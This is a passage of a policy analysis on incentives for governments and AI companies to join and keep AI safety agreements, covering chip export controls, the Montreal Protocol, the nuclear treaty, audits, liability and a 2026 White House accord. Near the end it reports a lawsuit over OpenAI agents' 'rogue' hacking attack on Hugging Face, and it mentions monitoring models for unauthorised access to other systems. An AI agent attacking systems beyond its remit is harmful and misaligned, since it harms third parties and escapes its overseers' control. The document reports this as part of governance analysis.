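A penalty of 0.2 for racing has the same effect on a government's choice as a reward of 0.2 for restraint. Penalties are attractive to propose because they have to be imposed only when they fail to prevent racing, whereas a reward costs money whenever it works. But the threat of a penalty is harder to believe, since a government that cuts off trade with a rival usually hurts its own companies too.

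The reward in this game is a fifth of the benefit of very powerful AI, so if a government valued that benefit at $5 trillion, the fund would have to pay it $1 trillion. That is about five times what rich countries spend on foreign aid in a year. Nobody is likely to buy American or Chinese restraint outright. Incentives are more likely to work with countries that have less to gain from racing to develop AI, or for smaller concessions such as reporting incidents.

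### Four conditions for conditional access

Most proposals offer countries a useful good in return for accepting an agreement's terms. The parties then form a **club**, a group whose members get a benefit that they can deny to non-members, on condition that they keep the group's rules. For this to work, four things must be true:

- The giver can withhold the good from countries that refuse the terms.
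- The target wants the good and has no easy substitute.
- The target can rely on the giver to deliver.
- Delivering the good does not add to the danger that the agreement is supposed to reduce.

These conditions conflict. A good that is easy to withhold is also easy to take away later, so a cautious government will hesitate to depend on it. The things governments most want from the leaders in AI also tend to be the most dangerous to share.

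### Advanced chips

A few companies control each stage of making advanced chips, so governments can withhold chips more easily than almost anything else in AI. The United States began restricting their sale to China in 2022. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The following month, the Commerce Department began reviewing export applications case by case, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Chips passing through the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

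Few of the H200s licensed for China arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the number of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries were negligible. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that it was no longer shipping them. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) noted that the company had also left Chinese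 data centre revenue out of its next forecast.

The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that China had largely refused delivery of the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Chinese companies needed more and more computing power, but that Beijing restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. An incentive has to appeal to whoever makes the decision, which in this case was the government rather than the companies that wanted the chips.

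The H200 case shows that an older American chip is weak leverage over China, but Beijing might have responded differently to a better one. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best, and the Trump administration never agreed to let Nvidia sell China the generation in between, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The conditions on the American licences also protected American supply, security and revenue. They did not offer chips in return for AI safety, and they filled none of the gaps in the agreed texts.

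American policy also gives Beijing a reason not to rely on these chips. The United States loosened its rules in January, then in November tightened those on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, after which China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. Giving China chips in exchange for agreeing to a pause would also make the pause harder to police, because in Gan's model of a pause, the country that is behind can catch up faster if it has more computing power.

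Renting out computing power over the internet would reduce this danger. Dennis and colleagues point out that a provider can adjust or withdraw such access, and could check whether a customer was training a high-risk model. But renting would leave the customer even more dependent on the provider's goodwill.

Chips seem to work better as leverage over smaller countries. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. G42 wanted American technology and had no equally good alternative. The American government got a partner less tied to China, but not necessarily one with better safety rules.

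A chip agreement could also require countries to regulate frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring countries without certified regulation of frontier AI from importing advanced chips. Sellers could also require buyers to report how they use their largest chip clusters. This would begin to close the gap on models that companies use internally before release, which is hard to do with most other incentives.

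### Access to models

Access to an ordinary chatbot is weak leverage, even over a poor country. A company can refuse to serve a country over the internet, but it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. At the start of 2025, Dennis and colleagues wrote that most of the world could use free downloadable models close to the frontier, and Chinese companies have released many such models since.

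Price gives the leading companies some leverage. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 a month, which was about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A government might well accept some conditions in return for cheap access for its hospitals and schools. But prices are falling quickly, and a discount would not help the third or so of the world's people who have no reliable internet connection.

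Early access to the most capable models would be a stronger incentive. A government could use such a model to find weaknesses in its power grid before attackers did. Providing access over the internet is safer than handing over the model, because the company that developed it can keep it on its own computers, limit what users do with it and cut off anyone who misuses it. Some danger would remain, because a model that can find weaknesses in a country's own grid can usually find them in a neighbour's.

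The American and Chinese governments do not own most of these models, so they would need their companies' cooperation to reliably offer access. They could promise access in a treaty and require companies to provide it, but a later government could still restrict exports. In return, the countries receiving access could agree to report incidents involving the models. This is one of the more promising exchanges, because the companies would learn about failures abroad and the reporting countries would get help fixing them.

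### Entry to markets

Countries that can do without foreign chips and models may still want to sell abroad. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed using this interest in exports through an International AI Organization (IAIO). Its founding states would agree on minimum standards. The organisation would then check each country's AI regulation against them and certify the country, not its companies.

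The trade limits would give countries a reason to join. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods or their supply chains included AI, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the standards could include these bans, so every new member would have to impose them too. Each new member would increase the pressure on countries still outside, so the scheme could start with just a few major countries. The scheme would not cover AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

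One model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list", which makes foreign banks warier of them. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and passed a series of new laws to get off it. But the pressure had changed governments' laws much more than their practices. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had adequate laws, but many were having trouble making them work.

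Market access meets the second and fourth conditions well. Nearly every government wants to export, and importing shoes from a country doesn't spread dangerous AI. Withholding access is harder, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model designed the shoes or scheduled the factory. A ban on all goods made with such models might soon apply to nearly everything a country made, while a ban on AI products alone would put little pressure on a country that sells none.

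The scheme also depends heavily on which countries join. If the United States, China and the EU were all members, few other countries could afford to stay out. If China were outside, members would have to threaten a country that exports more than $3 trillion of goods a year, and Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that members would carry out the threat. Certification is therefore a poor way to get the great powers to agree, but once they have agreed, it is a good way to extend their agreement to everyone else.

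A trade ban could fill more gaps than any other incentive, because the founders could write incident reporting, rules on internal use and conditions for halting development into the standards. But they would first have to agree on these terms, since a ban can't enforce wording they dropped to reach a compromise. Military AI would also still be excluded.

### How the Montreal Protocol became hard to refuse

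In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries had a reason to free-ride, since everyone benefits from the ozone layer whoever protects it. Yet by 2009 every member of the UN had joined.

The Montreal Protocol required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties, and later also to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade restrictions made the agreement self-enforcing, because once enough countries had joined, each of the others did better by joining too.

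Suppose, for example, that there are ten equal countries, trade with each partner is worth 1, and complying costs a country 2 more than it gains from its own cuts. Members and outsiders don't trade with each other. If six of a country's nine partners are members, it gets 3 by staying out and 6 − 2 = 4 by joining, so it joins. If only five are members, it gets 4 by staying out and 5 − 2 = 3 by joining, so it stays out. Once seven countries are in, no member wants to leave and the other three want to join. With five members or fewer, every member wants to leave and the club collapses.

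The protocol's drafters dealt with this by delaying its entry into force until at least eleven parties, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified. No country had to take on the obligations of membership while too few had joined for the protocol to work. Barrett also explained that the trade threat was believable because members had their own reason to block the trade. If outsiders had been free to sell CFCs to members, production would have moved to those outside countries and undone the cuts. Members rarely had to punish anyone.

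China and India still stayed out, because both expected to make many more refrigerators and saw no reason to pay extra for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries would pay the agreed extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund started with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. It is hard to say whether the trade restrictions or the money mattered more, since they came within a few years of each other. Together they meant that a poor country could lose trade if it stayed out and would pay little to switch if it joined.

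The Montreal Protocol is also the best precedent for getting governments to accept stronger terms after they join. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. By 1992 the parties had agreed instead to end production by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. If they cannot reach consensus, they can tighten cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every party without new ratification. A similar rule for AI would let governments start with a modest list of dangerous activities and strengthen the limits as they learned more, although a great power would be wary of letting other countries bind it by vote.

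AI differs from CFCs in important ways. CFCs were a small part of most countries' economies, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes. The American government estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. No comparable estimate exists for holding back AI, and no substitute would give a government the military advantage it hoped to get by racing.

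The trade restrictions are also harder to copy. A laboratory can test whether a refrigerator contains CFCs. But in 1993 the parties to the protocol decided that it was not feasible to ban goods made *with* CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. Trager and colleagues' import ban would face this problem on a much larger scale.

### Money and training

Dennis and colleagues define **benefit sharing** as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. They divide it into sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. Money is the most flexible of these, because a country can spend it on whatever it needs most. One scheme, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold.

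Poor countries want money, and a government can easily withhold it from countries that refuse an agreement. Paying for clinics or internet cables also adds little to the danger from AI. But rich countries have a poor record of delivering aid. They have long had a UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on it, but in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded that target, according to Dennis and colleagues. American export financing for AI has also been too small to influence any government's AI policy. Dennis and colleagues found that the country's export bank had approved less than $8 million for foreign purchases of AI over more than three and a half years.

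A country that plans around promised money and doesn't get it may be worse off than if it had been promised nothing. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's would lower this risk, since its rich members contribute in three-year cycles and the recipients share control of its spending. But an AI fund would need to define what it was paying for. It is fairly clear how much it costs to replace a factory's chemicals, but not training an advanced model that Kenya could not have afforded probably costs the country nothing.

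Paying for specific duties would be easier. Rich countries could finance an office that collects reports of AI incidents, or train officials to test models in local languages. Both would help close the gap on cross-border incident reports. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that current development could leave billions of people without meaningful access to AI's benefits. General aid would address that concern, but a government could take the money, sign the agreement and do little else.

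### A shared laboratory

Governments could also develop advanced AI together instead of distributing benefits from national projects. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues, describes a modest version called a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced systems and provide them to its members. Countries could get access in return for stricter regulation at home or limits on military AI. The collaborative might also ease a race by giving countries outside the two great powers a capable system of their own.

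Ho and colleagues doubted parts of their own proposal. Poor countries often lack the electricity, training and local companies to use a powerful model. A collaborative that distributed general-purpose systems widely might also spread the abilities its members had agreed to control.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes avoiding that second problem by keeping the most powerful systems in a single secure facility and sharing the results. Nobody else would be allowed to train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that the hundred-thousand-chip data centre in the earlier example would reach in about seven hours. Members would deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join. They would first share the facility's scientific results, such as new medicines, and later the income from safe general-purpose systems.

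Medicines are good to share because another country can use a discovery at little extra cost, but this also makes them hard to withhold. Once a laboratory publishes a cure, a country that refused to join can copy it. Few governments would want to defend denying patients a cancer treatment because of their own government's AI policy.

MAGIC would fill the gap on conditions for halting development and restrict AI research on AI to one place. But it would make another gap, on the concentration of power, much more serious, since whoever controlled the laboratory would control the only advanced AI in the world. It also offers the least to the United States, whose agreement it needs most. The United States would give up its lead, while a poor country would gain a share in something it could never build. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave the politics of the moratorium aside, so they do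 not explain why an American president would accept this.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares three incentives for joining a treaty and finds benefit sharing and trade more promising than joint research. Its case for trade is based partly on a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties had mostly failed to have their intended effects, except in trade and finance. The review also found that treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better. The treaty proposed in the paper does not exempt an international laboratory.

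The success of trade treaties is weaker support for trade penalties than it looks. Governments that sign these treaties usually want to trade anyway, so their compliance does not show that a threat to trade would make a government obey a safety rule it disliked. States may also accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. The Montreal Protocol is better evidence because its parties used trade limits to protect the ozone layer, an aim separate from trade.

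### The nuclear bargain

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the usual model for offering countries access to technology in exchange for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate in good faith towards giving them up.

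Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Joining meant much more than signing, because the treaty tied membership to a specific duty that inspectors could check. It is less clear how much the offer of peaceful nuclear technology contributed, because many countries didn't want nuclear weapons and mainly wanted their neighbours to stay without them, while others relied on American protection.

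Sharing the technology also had dangers. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller disagreed in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), arguing that energy programmes also make a country easier to monitor and more vulnerable to sanctions. Both could be right if the technology makes a weapon easier to build while the conditions attached to it make a weapons programme easier to detect and punish.

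After India's nuclear test, the main suppliers formed a group to control nuclear exports. In 2008 the group exempted India, allowing it to buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. Countries that had accepted limits to get such technology could see that India had got it without accepting the same limits. Members have less reason to keep to an agreement's terms when outsiders can get the same benefit.

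The nuclear bargain would be more dangerous if applied to AI. A country normally has to enrich power-station fuel much further to make a bomb, and inspectors can look for signs of this. A general-purpose AI model may need no such step. A model that helps chemists find medicines may also help them find poisons, and people with a copy of it can often remove its safeguards. Governments that want to imitate the nuclear bargain would do better to share medicines, forecasts and supervised access to models than the models themselves.

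### Pressure and resentment

The nuclear treaty has also caused lasting resentment, because most of its members agreed not to acquire a weapon that five of them kept, and they complain that the five have not done enough to disarm. A treaty that let American and Chinese companies build advanced AI and stopped everyone else would invite similar resentment, and the excluded countries would be right that it protected the leaders' advantage as well as everyone's safety.

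Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones. A state might offer computing power on the condition that the recipient uses only that state's cloud services, or doesn't develop competing models. The recipient would then depend more on foreign technology, whereas many poorer governments want sharing to make them less dependent. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that rivalry between the United States and China already influences how AI's benefits spread. A poor country that accepts an offer from one may therefore lose something from the other.

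Clubs also raise the question of who writes the rules. Ho and colleagues point out that like-minded countries can make decisions more easily by themselves, but may then find it harder to bring in others. In the model by Downs and colleagues discussed earlier, however, late entrants accept a high standard set by the founders. The model probably holds best when latecomers want the benefits badly and have no rival club to join. In AI, a government that dislikes an American club's terms can now turn to China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

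Conditions are still useful despite the resentment they can cause, because unconditional help would give governments no reason to accept stronger rules. The Montreal fund suggests a better way to attach them. Its executive committee has equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries, so the governments that receive the money help decide the conditions. Poorer countries could have the same share of votes in an AI fund or certification body, at least on incident reporting and the use of benefits. The countries that train advanced AI would probably refuse to let poorer countries decide what happens inside AI laboratories.

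### What voters might accept

Presidents and ministers also face incentives at home, since voters could punish them for giving away technology or reward them for reducing a danger. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which about 70% thought that AI needed regulation and 76% favoured international laws. But respondents were not asked to choose between a treaty and their own country's lead, so the results are little evidence of what voters would give up for a treaty.

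In 2018, Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Overall, 61% opposed using them in war, including majorities in the United States, China and Russia. This result is useful because it concerns something specific that governments could ban. However, respondents had just read that the UN was reviewing the weapons' moral and legal implications, and they had not been told what a rival army might do.

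Michael Horowitz found in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) that Americans were considerably more willing to develop autonomous weapons after reading that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Voters seem more willing to accept restraint if they expect others to show it, like the countries in an assurance game.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, tested this more directly on rivalry with China. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and randomly gave some of them a message about national advantage, the risk of war or shared humanity. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. In a separate question, they asked whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some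 advantages. On average, people agreed somewhat with both, and the messages made little difference.

The same tension appears in a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, but nearly as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A president could therefore cite the survey to support either signing an agreement or refusing to.

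In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) showed 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary climate treaties with randomly varied terms. People preferred treaties that cost less, shared the costs fairly, included more countries and imposed a small penalty for breaking promises. If voters think about AI similarly, wide participation and enforcement would make an agreement easier to defend at home, even if they made it harder to negotiate.

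These surveys came before the AI incidents of 2026, which may have made voters more worried about losing control, or more determined to stay ahead of China. None of them measured whether voters would support letting a rival have advanced chips, or sending money abroad, in return for limits on AI that inspectors could check. A government that used the incentives described here would face that question.

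## Incentives for companies to fill omissions and keep their word

Governments can't carry out most agreements on advanced AI by themselves, because companies train the models, test them and decide who may use them. Getting a company to keep its promises is different from getting it to promise something its current policy omits, and an incentive that helps with one can hinder the other.

Heavier penalties for broken promises won't lead companies to fill omissions unless the companies also lose something by saying nothing. Suppose a company thinks it has a 20% chance of breaking a safety promise, and that breaking it would mean a $50 million fine. The promise has an expected cost of $10 million, while saying nothing is free. If a legislature raises the fine to $500 million, the company will try harder to keep the promises it has already made. But unless it can also cut its chance of failing,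 a new promise now has an expected cost of $100 million, and a careful lawyer would tell it to promise less.

### What companies did after promising

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies accepted them over the next year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

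The companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple, the last to join, 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did best where they had a commercial reason to. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure cannot be right, because the other five companies scored no more than two-thirds, so the average could not exceed 21%.

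These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose it gets a zero. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, largely because companies that make no such models passed automatically. The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without promising anything. Wang and colleagues recognise this and ask for future commitments to make it clear.

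By late 2025, four more companies had joined the sixteen that made the Seoul commitments, and twelve of the twenty had published the safety frameworks they had promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these twelve frameworks against risk-management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

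Stelling and colleagues say that low marks are natural in a young field. More seriously, they find that the frameworks are often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. A company can therefore keep its promise to publish a framework without committing to anything an outsider could check.

The G7's Hiroshima process instead relies on a common questionnaire, which the OECD launched in February 2025. Developers describe how they identify risks, test their models and protect them from theft. Twenty organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round that spring. The shared questions make the answers easier to compare than the Seoul frameworks. But the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, and a developer that doesn't respond might lose some goodwill but faces no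 other consequence.

### Public scores

A public score can hurt a company's reputation when it leaves an omission unfilled. In the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for sharing information was B+. The best grade for "existential safety", which covers preparation for systems that could escape human control, was D+, and six companies got an F in that area.

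It is hard to find evidence that companies change their behaviour because of these grades. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but either could have happened for other reasons. According to a Los Angeles Times article carried by Magzter, the top grade was also a C+ in the previous edition, when OpenAI and Anthropic shared it. In that article, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "just don't have the incentives to prioritize safety", which, if true, means the institute's index had not provided those incentives.

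Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the index's reviewers, the four highest-ranked companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A ranking puts little pressure on a company to keep a promise that its closest rivals are also abandoning, because breaking it doesn't put the company behind them.

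Grades would have more effect if they had financial consequences, for example if insurers charged badly graded companies more. The index would then need to measure company safety much more accurately. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

### Codes backed by law

In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI that companies can choose whether to sign. The AI Act imposes the underlying duties either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that refuse have to show this in some other way and can expect more questions from the European Commission. The code therefore rewards companies for accepting precise terms by making the law easier to follow.

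Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

The safety chapter covers two matters that most of the texts compared earlier omitted or treated weakly. It requires every signatory with a sufficiently capable model to assess the risk of loss of control. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, for example, so an American company may have to tell the EU about a failure that it would rather discuss only with the US government.

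Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. It is too early to tell whether fines improve performance. But most of the companies signed a year before the Commission could fine anyone, which suggests the prospect of enforcement was enough to get them to accept the terms.

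Signing has not made every company perform well. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral, the leading European developer and a signatory, last of the nine companies it assessed, though it published the ranking a month before the Commission could impose fines.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses a simpler method. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, a subject none of the six texts covers. The law therefore compels companies to disclose information on a few subjects, which no voluntary text can do. But it lets each company write its own framework, so a cautious company can reduce its legal risk by writing a vague one.

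### Who chooses the auditor

An audit can make it harder for a company to use a vague framework to avoid scrutiny, because an outsider examines what the company does as well as what it wrote. Illinois's SB 315 is an American example of compulsory auditing. Under such a law, the company has to explain to the auditor why it lacks a required procedure.

Some of the best evidence on audits comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a randomised experiment that tested an alternative. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely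 than the others to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution.

Auditing AI is much harder than measuring smoke, because evaluators have no agreed test for whether a company could lose control of a model. But the finding about incentives probably still applies, because an auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient whatever they are measuring.

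AI companies now mostly choose their own evaluators. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators embedded in a company should have no other significant business with it. Many non-profit evaluators avoid this conflict but have less money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model.

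A central fund like the one in the Gujarat experiment would address both concerns. Companies would pay into it in proportion to the computing power they use for training, and someone other than the companies would assign the evaluators.

### Courts, insurers and customers

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and he wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from its risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

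CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the lawsuit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. A deception claim can succeed only against a company that said something misleading, so on its own it would give companies a reason to say less. A public nuisance claim depends on the danger a company creates, regardless of what it promised. If Attorney General Bonta wins on that ground, companies could be liable for omissions as well as broken promises.

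The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that Bonta seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. Bonta says there were 80 known incidents. If each counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. If the court instead counted a million misled users, it would owe $2.5 billion.

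Liability works badly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. If removing the risk would cost $20 billion, society would gain $80 billion from removing it, but the company would do better to keep it.

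Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, because an insurer charges for risk in advance and can refuse to cover a company that takes too few precautions. American boiler insurers sent inspectors into factories in the nineteenth century for this reason. But AI companies have had few accidents for insurers to base a price on, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Also, nobody could insure a $10 trillion loss. The American scheme for nuclear accidents, in which every reactor operator contributes to a common pool after a disaster, covers only about $16 billion.

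Governments and other large customers can write safety terms into their contracts, so a company that omitted incident reporting from its policy would lose sales. But a government may want fewer limits on a model, and it can use its purchasing to punish a company for keeping them. In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

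### What employees can do

Employees often know about a broken promise before outsiders do. They can also put pressure on the company quickly, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and rivals are keen to hire them. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. After current and former employees protested, the company released people from these terms within days.

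A less encouraging case came in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and told CNBC that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

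SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Companies would also help evaluators by agreeing in advance on what staff may tell them, because an employee shouldn't have to guess whether she will be fired for answering a question.

### "We will if others do"

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pausing development of more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, regardless of what rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic removed this commitment and no longer expected to pause unless it had a significant lead.

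A serious argument for the change is that if one company pauses while the rest continue, the others may reach the same dangerous capabilities a little later, and the most careful company will have less influence over how those capabilities are used. In assurance game terms, Anthropic decided not to hold back alone. Its critics can answer that a promise to be careful matters most when it is hard to keep, and that a company that drops a promise when competition increases gives rivals less reason to trust its next one.

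Conditional promises can still produce joint restraint if some company is willing to go first. Suppose five companies would each slow down once enough of the others had. The first needs no others to have slowed down, the second needs one, and the rest need two, three and four. The first slows down, so the second does, and soon all five have. Now suppose the first company also needs one other. None of them slows down, although all five would stay slow if they had already slowed down. An observer might conclude that none of the companies wanted restraint, even though only one company's condition differs from the first case.

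The pledges on embedded evaluators followed something like the successful case. The public letter *Pacing the Frontier* took up the idea of a slower pace in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace and pledged that his company would embed independent evaluators whether or not others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match the pledge. By the end of the month, six companies had agreed at the White House to some form of outside assessment.

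Amodei did not offer to go first on slowing down. A company that slows down alone could lose the race, a bigger risk than giving up some privacy and staff time to embed evaluators. A promise to slow down if others do would also need a clear trigger. Without one, each company judges whether its rivals have done enough, and each has a reason to decide that they haven't. A company could say, for example, that it will limit training runs to a stated size once companies with 80% of the industry's computing power accept the same limit and let outsiders check.

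### The White House accord and its first deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long. It creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

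A government task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It met the companies on 3 December and agreed the first dates with them, which The Jerusalem Post published in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| What the accord asks for | First deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models in training and use, including for unauthorised access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
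| An internal team to check that the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
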